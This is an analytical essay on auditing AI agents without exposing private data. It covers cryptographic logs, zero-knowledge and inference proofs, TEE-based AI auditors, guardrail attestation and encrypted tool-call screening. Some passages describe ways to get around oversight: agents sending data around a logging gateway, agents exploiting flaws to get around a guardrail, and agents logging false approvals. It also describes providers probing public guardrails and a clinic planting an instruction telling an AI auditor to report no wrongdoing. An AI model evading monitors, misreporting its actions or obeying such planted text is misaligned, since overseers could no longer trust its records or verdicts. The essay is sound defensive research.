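Publishing the rules would solve much of this but would also help attackers avoid them. Anthropic already redacts its safety roadmap partly for this reason. A provider could instead publish a hash of each version of the rules and let an outside auditor read them in confidence. Customers could then see when the rules had changed, and the auditor could tell them whether the new rules still covered only the dangers listed in the contract. Tetali argues that encryption, protected hardware and remote attestation give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but counts software updates among the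 open problems. Updates are a hard problem because detection rules have to change quickly when attackers find a new method, and an auditor needs time to read each version.

A bank that caught its provider spying would leave and probably sue, so providers have some incentive not to spy. This is less reassuring for the clinic's patients, who have no contract with the provider and took no part in designing the system.

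### Ten thousand alerts and ninety attacks

Even rules written in good faith produce many false alarms when what they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose a provider's customers run 10 million sessions in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. If the software catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it will flag 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative because neither company's announcement gives a detection or false-alarm rate.

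- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9 percent

So more than 99 of every 100 alerts are false, even though the software wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand. For half of the alerts to be correct, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about nine in a million.

A human reviewer would normally sort these alerts by reading the text. Staff who see only a category and a severity have little basis for sorting them. A criminal breaking into a network and a security firm testing one for a client could both trigger a "cyber, severe" alert. Staff could check the account's age and who pays for it, but a security firm is the kind of customer whose legitimate work sets off such alerts.

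A second program can reread the flagged sessions more carefully. If it clears 90 percent of the false alerts and confirms 90 percent of the true ones, 1,000 false and 81 true alerts remain. About 7.5 percent of the alerts are now true, but the system misses nine more attacks. Further rounds help less than they would at these rates, because programs that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

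Customers are in a better position to sort the alerts, because each has the text and knows whether it hired someone to test its network. Spread evenly over 2,000 customers, 10,090 alerts a month come to about five each. A bank's security team could handle five alerts in a morning. The clinic has no security team, so its manager would have to work out whether an alert about toxic substances came from someone plotting a poisoning or a nurse asking a routine question about overdoses.

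This division of labour fails for dishonest customers, who will mark every alert as a mistake. For them, the provider could wait until an account has produced several alerts. A harmless account with 1,000 sessions would produce one false alert on average. If the errors were independent, fewer than 4 in 1,000 such accounts would reach five alerts. But the errors are not independent in practice. The security firm does the same kind of work every day, so it will reach five alerts quickly. A five-alert threshold would also miss an attacker who needs only three sessions.

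A provider without access to content can sensibly use alerts to slow an account down, ask for an explanation or require more checks, but such an alert is weak grounds for calling the police. Even where reviewers can read conversations, outsiders have trouble judging the results. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI published that figure without a baseline. The referrals could reflect careful selection from thousands of alerts or a failure to notice most of the danger. Providers that hide content from their staff could at least publish how many alerts they issued and how many of those alerts were confirmed by customers.

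### Clio and the counting of conversations

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties if it only wants to know what people use its models for and doesn't need to catch anyone. In December 2024, Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Another program groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst can then see, for example, what share of conversations were about debugging software, but can't open them.

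Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This result shows how well Clio recovers broad categories, but not whether it would notice a few unusual conversations.

Clio proved useful for safety work. It found a group of accounts that were using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although each conversation looked innocent on its own. It also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers, which had flagged people for uploading their own CVs or planning fights in Dungeons & Dragons. But the view that protected users' privacy did not let analysts identify the accounts behind a group, so to act on what Clio found, Anthropic needed a version that let a small number of authorised staff do so.

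Clio's protection depends on several models all working correctly and has no mathematical guarantee. In 2026 researchers tested it with an attack called Cliopatra, which adds carefully written conversations to the data so that a victim's conversation is grouped with them. In tests on artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographic details and one symptom could extract that person's medical history from Clio's output in 39 percent of cases.

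Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on a model's judgment. It requires that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any published result. For a system M, any two collections of data D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε limits how much one person's data can change the likelihood of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one person's data can make no result more than about 2.7 times as likely. For a simple count in which each person appears at most once, a provider can meet this standard by adding random noise that keeps the reported count within 3 of the true one about 95 percent of the time.

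Google researchers applied this idea to conversations in 2025 with a system called Urania. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, picks out common keywords using noisy counts, and has a model write a description from those keywords alone. The researchers compared it with a simplified version of Clio. An attack meant to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some comparisons, models acting as judges preferred Urania's descriptions up to 70 percent of the time, though stronger privacy settings generally reduced the detail.

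The noise that protects individuals also hides rare events. An error of 3 makes no practical difference to a count of 40,000 clinics using agents to order drugs, but it can make two accounts planning an attack disappear from the count or appear to be five. Nobody could use such counts to find 100 harmful sessions among 10 million. A provider could, however, use them to discover that agents at hundreds of clinics had begun confusing 5 mg with 10 mg, which would be a good reason to examine the model. A clinic's manager would still have to open the log to learn whether the agent had made that mistake in the clinic's own order.

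## Proving facts about a log without showing it

The patient wants an answer about her name without having to trust the clinic, but she doesn't need to read the whole log. Similarly, an inspector checking the clinic's spending needs information about the payments, not the patient files stored next to them. The clinic can use cryptography to prove the answers to some such questions while keeping most of the log hidden, but only if it fixes the log's contents before anyone asks.

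### Merkle trees and salted commitments

A hash of the whole log would commit the clinic to its contents, but nobody could check that hash without the whole log. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, lets the clinic show one entry and prove that it belongs to the log without showing the others.

1. For each entry m, the software picks a secret random value s, called a salt, and computes the commitment C = H(s ‖ m).
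2. It joins the commitments in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It then pairs and hashes those, and after ten rounds a single hash remains, the root.
3. The clinic gives the 32-byte root to an outsider, such as a patients' association. The root reveals nothing about the entries.
4. Later, the clinic shows an inspector the tablet order, its salt, its position in the log and ten other hashes, one for each round.
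5. The inspector computes the order's commitment, joins it with the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the result matches the association's root, the order was in the log when the clinic handed over the root.

The ten hashes take up 320 bytes. A log of about a million entries would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because each doubling of the log adds one hash.

The first of the ten hashes is the commitment to the neighbouring entry, which may concern another patient. With 3,000 patients and four strengths, an unsalted order in a fixed form would have only 12,000 possible versions for a given day, and a laptop could hash them all in under a second to find the one that matches. Adding a random 128-bit salt to the entry before hashing makes this search infeasible.

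Many designs add a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Removing or swapping entries in the middle breaks a link.

None of this helps if the clinic has the only copy of the root, because it could rewrite the log and compute a new root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that running an append-only log inside the organisation under audit does not remove the need to trust that organisation.

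### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) build these parts into a logging system for agents. For each action, the recorder stores what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent had read, the code version and who delegated the task. The full details go into encrypted storage. The chain and the tree contain only a short record of each event, with a hash of the details, and the tool's name and the time in readable form.

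The recorder groups events into batches called epochs, of 100 events each in most of the tests. At the end of epoch t it computes the Merkle root M_t and links it to the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

It then publishes R_t on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on who should hold it. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events costs $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

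The recorder derives a separate encryption key for each event from a key for the epoch. The clinic can therefore give an inspector the keys to three events out of a thousand. But a court that obtains an epoch's key can decrypt every event in that epoch.

To test the system, the researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. Adding the Merkle tree exposed every edit and deletion. Only the published roots exposed a fork, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of the log, so that the clinic could show one to the patient and the other to the inspector. The tests confirm that the parts behave as the mathematics predicts, but they do not show how a determined human attacker would fare.

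The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

The design has two drawbacks for an auditor of the clinic. It omits the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it, though AISI's investigators found such reasoning crucial. The published design also doesn't salt the hash of an event's details, although a salt would be easy to add. Without one, someone who holds the record of a short, predictable event could guess its details and check each guess against the hash.

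### Notarised transcripts

A tamper-evident log can be false from the start. If the clinic's software changes the model's "5 mg" to "10 mg" and then records that the model wrote 10 mg, the hash chain protects the false entry just as it would a true one. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) address this in *VET Your Agent* by collecting evidence from the connection between the agent software and the provider.

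An ordinary encrypted web connection leaves no such evidence, because both ends share the same session keys and the clinic could forge a transcript of the provider's answer. Grigor and colleagues use a protocol called TLSNotary, which splits the clinic's side of the connection between the clinic and an outside notary so that neither can complete the session alone. The clinic can read the transcript, and the notary signs a commitment to it without seeing the text. The clinic can later reveal chosen parts, such as the line with the dose, and keep the patient files and its account password hidden.

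In tests with five commercial models, a notarised call took 1.16 to 1.77 times as long as an ordinary one in the first exchange, and 1.9 to 7.9 times as long by the 32nd. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary call took 1.8 seconds, the first notarised call 2.5 and the 32nd 6.6. The delay grows because the software resends the whole conversation each time, as the clinic's agent does. The paper's headline overhead of "typically under 3×" therefore fits short sessions better than long agent runs.

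Routing the traffic through a proxy inside a TEE added less overhead, at most about 20 percent, but it relies on the hardware to keep the plaintext secret. The researchers built a trading agent that used such a proxy for public market prices and notarised only the model's decisions.

An auditor who relies on these transcripts has to trust that the notary won't help the clinic cheat and that the provider returns its model's real answer. The clinic can also withhold a transcript or reuse an old one. But if the clinic had notarised its agent's traffic in October, it could now prove whether "10 mg" came from the provider or from its own software.

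### Revealing some fields and hiding others

The Merkle tree above can reveal only whole entries. An inspector may need an order's date, product and approver but have no right to see the patient's name. Designers of digital identity documents had the same problem, because a person who proves their age with a driving licence shouldn't have to reveal their address.

One of their solutions is SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens), a format that the internet's standards body published in 2025. The signer adds a separate salt to each field, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The holder receives the signed list along with all the fields and salts, and passes on only those it wants to reveal. For the tablet order, the clinic could send the inspector the signed list and the following:

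| Field | What the clinic sends | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "14 October 2026" and its salt | The date |
| Product | "Tablets, 10 mg, one box" and its salt | The product and strength |
| Approver | The manager's name and its salt | Who approved the order |
| Patient | Nothing | That the record may have another field |

The inspector hashes each disclosed field with its salt, finds the result in the list and checks the signature. The inspector sees only a salted hash of the patient's name, and nobody can practically recover the name from it by guessing.

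With SD-JWT, the signature and the hashes are the same each time the clinic shows the record. If the clinic shows the product to an insurer and the approver to a regulator, the insurer and the regulator can match the signatures and combine what they know. This is often harmless for a business order, and may even help them confirm that they are discussing the same one. It is worse for a patient whose record goes to several organisations. The usual fix is to issue many copies with different salts and use each copy once, but the signer can still recognise a copy that a recipient passes back. The number of hashes also reveals how many fields are hidden, unless the signer adds decoy hashes.

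BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, avoid showing the same signature to every recipient. The signer signs all the fields together, and the clinic keeps that signature to itself. For each recipient, the clinic computes a new proof that it holds a valid signature on a record containing the revealed fields. Each proof uses fresh randomness, so recipients can't match two proofs to each other, and the signer can't match either proof to the signature it issued.

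The revealed fields can still link the proofs, for example if both contain the same invoice number. The signer's public key also narrows down the source, and identifies it if only one clinic's records carry that key. Someone with a large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, while SD-JWT works with any ordinary signature scheme, including those designed to resist quantum computers.

Who signs the record matters more than which format the signer uses. If the clinic signs its own record, the inspector learns only that the clinic once wrote down those values. The approver field is especially easy to get wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent logs a confirmation in its own chat window and then emails a document, although the firm's authorisation server holds no approval for that email. A record naming the person who clicked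 would still look valid. The signature should therefore come from the system in which the person approved the action, and it should cover the recipient and the contents, much as the signed payment mandates described earlier do for purchases.

### A zero-knowledge proof about payments

Selective disclosure can't establish facts about fields that stay hidden. Suppose the inspector wants to check that every payment in October was at most 2,000 euros and went to a supplier on an approved list. A zero-knowledge proof lets the clinic establish this without revealing the amounts or which suppliers it used.

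The inspector knows the Merkle root, the limit, the approved list and the number of entries. The entries and their salts stay hidden. The statement is:

*For every i from 1 to 1,024, entry i and its salt produce leaf i of the tree with this root. If entry i is a payment, its amount is at most 2,000 and its payee is on the list.*

The clinic's software has to turn this into equations, using arithmetic modulo a large prime p. The list is the easy part. If the approved suppliers have the numbers 14, 27 and 31, each payee x must satisfy

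(x − 14)(x − 27)(x − 31) = 0

For supplier 27, the middle factor is zero. For supplier 40, the product is 26 × 13 × 9 = 3,042, so the equation fails.

To prove that a payment is within the 2,000-euro limit, the software must show that d = 2,000 − a is not negative, where a is the amount. It writes d as 11 binary digits, and the equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces each digit b to be 0 or 1. A payment of 1,250 euros leaves 750, or 01011101110 in binary. A payment of 2,500 euros leaves −500, which equals p − 500 in arithmetic modulo p and is far too large for 11 digits.

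This check can wrongly accept a very large payment. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, uses the prime p = 2,130,706,433. With that prime, a payment of 2,130,706,393 euros would give d = 2,040, which fits into 11 binary digits, so the payment would pass. Requiring the amount itself to fit into 11 binary digits fixes this. *Sable* guards against the same problem throughout, because a dishonest prover can pass if an equation holds modulo p but not for ordinary whole numbers. So even though nobody reviews the payments, the inspector needs an expert to review the equations.

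In outline, the software then combines the equations into polynomials and commits to them. The inspector's software picks a random point, and the clinic's software sends back the polynomials' values there, masked so they reveal nothing about the entries. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false statement passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. In practice, the clinic's software derives the random point from a hash of the commitments, so the clinic can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

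The inspector learns only that the statement is true, but even that can reveal too much if the inspector may keep asking. An inspector who changed the limit each time to halve the remaining range would find the largest payment to the nearest euro in 11 questions. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions the inspector may ask, as well as on the method.

A proof like this can be quick to produce. Hashing 1,024 entries of 512 bytes each and building the tree takes about 9,200 runs of the basic step in BLAKE3, a common hash function. Solberg measured 0.16 seconds on one graphics processor for a block of 65,536 such steps. That timing is only a rough guide, because it leaves out some of the work and Sable isn't zero-knowledge.

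The same method applies to the patient's question. Her name is the public value, and the equations compare it with the text at every position in every outgoing message. The proof would cover messages that contain the exact spelling of her name but not messages that describe her in other words, because equations can't capture what a sentence means.

### Proving the model's own computation

Zero-knowledge methods can also prove that a specific model produced a given answer from a given prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A notarised transcript would not expose the substitution if the provider itself made it, but a proof of the computation would.

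Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for models of useful size. The older figures below come from *DiFR* (2025), which reviews earlier systems, and from two papers that timed existing provers, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). The last two rows come from Solberg, who describes Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve.

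| System | Model | Reported proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| DeepProve, on 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Small, 0.1 billion | 104 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
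| Sable, on one graphics processor | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve, on one graphics processor | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

Sable takes about 0.023 seconds per token, which is over 100,000 times faster than the 2025 compiler, on a model more than four times as large. The two use different hardware and their proofs hide different things, but such differences don't explain a gap that large.

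Proving an answer still takes much longer than generating it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the 32-billion-parameter model, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At rental prices for graphics processors, a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the clinic's agent made 20 such requests for each order, proving them all would add $1.28 to each order. The provider could also wait and prove only disputed runs, if someone had kept the prompts and the random seed.

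Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to make the computation exact enough to prove. The converted 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. A customer who wants proofs has to use this converted model, which is somewhat less accurate.

Because Sable isn't zero-knowledge, each proof reveals some values from inside the computation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models. It would also be a poor choice when the inspector must not learn anything about the patient files in the prompt.

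FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, a competitor, FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short. Solberg also concedes that FlashProve's proofs are much smaller and that its protocol has a machine-checked security proof.

Other researchers accept weaker or narrower guarantees to save time or space. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation with a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The provider then reveals only the values along a path through the network, and the client checks them in 12 milliseconds. This exposes some of the model's weights, and because the client checks only a sample, it can miss a small change. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation piece by piece,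 with each proof below 4 kilobytes, but its reported times cover only pieces about as wide as those in GPT-2 Small.

Like attestation, even a perfect proof would not show that the order was right, because the correct model can still write the wrong dose.

### Messages that never reached the log

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) describes verifying an audit trail as confirming that it is accurate and complete. The methods above deal with accuracy but offer almost no protection against missing entries.

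Suppose the clinic's agent also sent the patient's name to a marketing company, and the software never logged the message. The root would match, the chain would be unbroken, and a zero-knowledge proof that no other logged message contained her name would be valid. The log would be identical if the agent had never sent the message, so no test that reads only the log can distinguish the two cases, however good the cryptography. Zhao proves a similar result under a formal model and concludes that a claim about all of an agent's actions needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

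Agent Flight Recorder states that completeness is not one of its goals. Grigor and colleagues prove "completeness" in the cryptographic sense, which means that an honest proof always passes.

The simplest partial remedy is to number the entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a control point on a separate machine that approves or denies each of the agent's tool requests and gives each decision a number and the hash of the previous one. Deleting entry 512 leaves a visible gap between 511 and 513. Someone who rewrites the whole table can close the gap, so an outsider still has to hold a recent hash to detect this. When a retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted details but keeps the numbered rows, so the clinic can delete patient data without breaking the chain. The numbering doesn't cover messages that don't reach the control point.

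*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for what it observed, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public Merkle log. If the supplier did this, the clinic could not erase the evidence of a second message, though an inspector would need the clinic's help to decrypt the receipt. The scheme works only if the receiver takes part, and a marketing company that wants patients' names has a strong reason not to issue a receipt.

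The most thorough remedy is to send everything through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. Only the gateway holds the passwords, so a supplier's system would reject an order that the agent tried to send directly. The gateway adds the passwords to permitted requests and logs those requests. An auditor can then compare the gateway's log with the agent's in both directions, as Zhao recommends. A delivery missing from the agent's log is an omission, and a message that the agent logged but the gateway never delivered may be an invention.

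This works only for connections that the gateway controls. An agent that can run programs on a computer with open internet access may find a way to send data around the gateway, and an employee may paste the agent's output into a personal email. If the clinic runs the gateway, the patient also has to trust the clinic not to switch it off temporarily. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a TEE so that outsiders can use remote attestation to confirm that it ran the published code, but attestation would not show that data had no other way to leave.

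| Remedy | What it can expose | What still escapes | Whom the patient has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered entries | Entries deleted after logging | Actions that never got a number | Whoever assigns the numbers, and an outsider with a recent hash |
| Receipts from receivers | Messages the clinic left out of its log | Messages to anyone who issues no receipts | The receivers |
| A gateway | Anything that went through it but is missing from the agent's log | Other ways out | Whoever runs the gateway and closes the other exits |

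So the clinic can't prove that its agent sent the patient's name to nobody else, but it can make a narrower claim that someone could check. Zhao would have the clinic state the rule, the period, the records and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide, before anyone opens a record. For example, the clinic could claim that no message through its mail gateway, ordering connection or payment service in October contained her name, apart from the order of 14 October.

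One authentic message that contradicts this claim would disprove it, even if other records were missing. Supporting it requires complete records from all three routes, so if the mail gateway's log for a single afternoon is lost, the right verdict is "undecidable". If the clinic had made the broader claim that its agent had never passed on her name at all, the phone call in which the supplier's clerk mentioned her name would have disproved it.

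## Auditors that run inside protected hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show whether a patient's exact name appears in a log, but not whether a clinic's agent handled her file carefully. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calls this the semantic gap. Better records don't close the gap. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an audit trail records whatever an agent does and a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs whatever code someone loads into it, but neither can show whether the agent's aim was legitimate.

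A human auditor could judge such questions by reading the log, but would see the patient files in the process. An AI model could read the log instead, and if it runs where the data is sealed, people outside need to see only its verdict. Researchers have published several similar designs since 2025, though the designs audit different things and one uses no protected hardware.

### Questions with four possible answers

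Rowstron, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, divides an audit among three AI agents. The Prover works for the owner of the data, the Verifier works for whoever has questions about it, and the Auditor runs in a TEE that both sides trust. If the patient's lawyer wanted to question the clinic's log, the audit would go like this:

1. The clinic's Prover signs a ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the Auditor may look something up for each, for example to 50.
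2. The Prover starts the Auditor. Both sides use remote attestation to check that it runs the published code.
3. The Prover hashes every file in the log and gives the Auditor the list of hashes. If a file changes during the audit, its hash no longer matches and the Auditor stops.
4. The lawyer asks a broad question, and the Verifier breaks it into small ones.
5. The Auditor searches and reads the files, then answers each small question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter written in ordinary code blocks any other output.
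6. The Prover countersigns the answer, and the lawyer receives a signed certificate for it. At the end, the Auditor writes up its reasons in a report that only the clinic can decrypt.

Rowstron tested the system on software rather than agent logs, treating the public code from 21 computer science papers as private and asking five broad questions about each project. An audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

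Two of the questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The answer was a plain yes in 37 of 42 cases, and the five exceptions looked correct when Rowstron inspected them. When the Verifier received a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no.

The system was less consistent on the other three questions, which asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. These questions concern only the code, so swapping the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed.

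Rowstron also gave the same material to Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, with full access to the code. Its answers differed from the Auditor's in 11 of 105 cases, all on those three questions. In one project, the Auditor accepted the code as complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty shells. Gemini CLI is not a fully independent check, because both systems used Google's models.

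The tests also used an imitation TEE, because Rowstron's processor had no suitable one. The Auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini model over the internet, which hides the data from the Verifier but not from Google. A small model could run inside the TEE instead, but Rowstron did not evaluate that version and expects it to judge less well. Private inference for frontier models could let the Auditor use a stronger model without exposing the data to the model's provider.

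### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. Customers normally have to take a developer's word that an agent has one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for developers to prove it.

The developer loads a published guardrail into a TEE, together with a program that passes every message through it. The hardware measures both before the developer adds the private agent, which the measurement doesn't include. For each request, the TEE signs a statement that contains the measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. The user checks the measurement against the published guardrail and the hash against the answer they received. The design keeps the developer's agent secret from users, but it isn't meant to hide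 users' messages from the developer.

Jin and colleagues built a chatbot for the messaging service Telegram this way. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. The guardrails and the agent took 25 to 38 percent longer to run than without a TEE, and signing added a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, while an ordinary one that could run the same agent cost 1 cent.

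They warn that developers should not advertise such a proof as proof of safety, for these reasons:

- The guardrail makes mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, caught only 54 percent of unsafe cases, and 41 percent of the cases it flagged were harmless.
- The guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until a harmful answer gets through. A financial news agent could then give false advice with a valid proof attached.
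- The agent might exploit a flaw in the measured program to get around the guardrail. Limiting the developer's private part to text instructions, with no code that can run, reduces this risk.

The clinic's guardrail could be the filter for patients' names described earlier. The supplier's system could then refuse messages without a proof that the filter ran, so the clinic could not quietly switch it off. A message that describes a patient without naming them would still get through, and it would carry a valid proof.

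### Scoring planned calls in encrypted form

The clinic might also hire a security firm to check its agent's tool calls before they take effect. To judge whether a message to the supplier goes too far, the firm would need the nurse's instruction, the message and the files behind it, so another company would be reading patient data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that uses homomorphic encryption rather than a TEE to let the firm compute on encrypted data without reading it.

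A program on the clinic's side, called the controller, can read everything. It turns the instruction, the planned call and the relevant history into a list of numbers (256 in the version the researchers timed), encrypts the list and sends it to the firm. The firm's server compares it with encrypted lists made from known unsafe calls and returns similarity scores that the server can't read. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one reaches a threshold. Otherwise it releases exactly the call it submitted, and any change to the call requires a new check.

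The encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds, or about two-thirds of a second including preparation but not network delays. In 760 comparisons, encryption never changed a decision.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 recorded calls, with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to about 10 percent. It caught 82 percent of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. At that rate, if the clinic's agent made 20 harmless calls for each order, SealCall would block about three of them. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, caught 94 percent and wrongly flagged 11 percent. It also ran about four times as fast under the same encryption, so the encryption does not explain SealCall's weaker results.

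SealCall did worst at judging whether a call was permitted, the judgement that matters most for preventing leaks. The researchers constructed 80 situations, each with a safe and an unsafe case. The planned call was the same in both cases, but the permission behind it differed, for instance because the user had approved a different recipient. They wrote each case in two ways, and neither SealCall nor any other method they tried got all four versions right in any situation. The clinic's agent has to make this kind of distinction every day, since a patient's name may belong in a message to the pharmacy that fills her prescription but not in one to a wholesaler.

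SealCall also assumes that the firm follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest server could make up a score and return it validly encrypted, and the controller would not notice.

### A test score tied to a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of a model, not of what an agent has done with it. The company that built the model doesn't want to give the auditor its weights, the numbers that training produced, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the company can't train the model to pass.

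In this design, an auditor and a regulator first agree on a test. The company and the auditor then each send their encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed statement in a public log ties this result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Later, when someone sends the model a prompt, a TEE confirms that the model's hash matches the recorded one before the model answers. The user receives a signed record that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its test result.

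The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It answered 51.4 percent of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The protected machine had no graphics processor, so it generated fewer than two tokens per second, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protected mode of NVIDIA's recent graphics processors adds less than 7 percent overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

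### Verdicts on secret code

*They don't care about this* (2026) notes that even when an attested program's code is public, most users can't check it and work out the right fingerprint themselves, so they have to rely on a community of experts. When a company keeps its agent's code secret, the experts can't check it either. Allen and colleagues argue that attestation then proves only that some code ran correctly.

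In their view, a zero-knowledge proof about the secret code would not be enough. It would prove something about a file, but not that the agent now answering is running that file. Properties such as "contains no known vulnerabilities" are also hard to turn into equations.

Their solution is to have a language model inside a TEE read the secret code and sign its verdict together with the code's hash. The agent's own attestation later contains the same hash:

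Audit: Sign(H(auditor) ‖ H(code) ‖ verdict)

Running agent: Sign(H(code) ‖ H(answer))

If the two values of H(code) match, the verdict applies to the program that produced the answer. The company can publish the hash without revealing its code.

An auditor usually reads source code, but the machine runs a compiled program, which has a different hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) therefore adds another protected program that compiles the source and signs both hashes. A customer can then trace the running program to its source, and the source to the auditor's verdict. The auditing and compiling tools must also be open to inspection, or the customer would be trusting a different secret program.

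A verdict can be tied to a log in the same way. Rowstron's Auditor begins with hashes that the clinic supplies on the day of the audit, so a dishonest clinic could alter the log first. If a patients' association already held the Merkle root of October's log, the Auditor could check the log against that root and include the root in its certificate. The patient would then know that the Auditor had read the log the clinic committed to in October, though entries that the clinic never logged would still be missing.

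| Design | What the patient could learn | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rowstron's Auditor | Whether a model that read the log thinks a message identified her | The model's judgement, or a gap in the log |
| Jin and colleagues' guardrail proof | That a published filter checked a particular message | The filter may have missed her description |
| Luo and colleagues' SealCall | Nothing, since only the clinic sees the scores | The clinic could ignore them |
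| Schnabl and colleagues' attested test | Which model wrote the message, and how it did on a test | A model with a good score can still leak a name |

### Misleading the auditor

The clinic could plant an instruction in a free-text note for any AI auditor to answer that no message identified anyone. Rowstron accepts that no filter can reliably keep such text out, because the Auditor has to read the files to judge them, and relies on deterrence instead. The clinic has to plant the text before the audit begins, the transcript's hash chain records that the Auditor read it, and the clinic signs the result, so cheating leaves signed evidence. The lawyer can also ask the Auditor whether the files show signs of such an attack.

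This reply works better for source code than for an agent's log, which is full of emails and web pages from strangers. If the supplier's agent had written the planted sentence, the clinic's signature on the log would not prove that the clinic planted it, and there would be no signature from the supplier. The evidence would also be in files the patient can't read, so she would need some other reason for suspicion before a court opened them. The attack may also have fooled the model that checks for signs of it.

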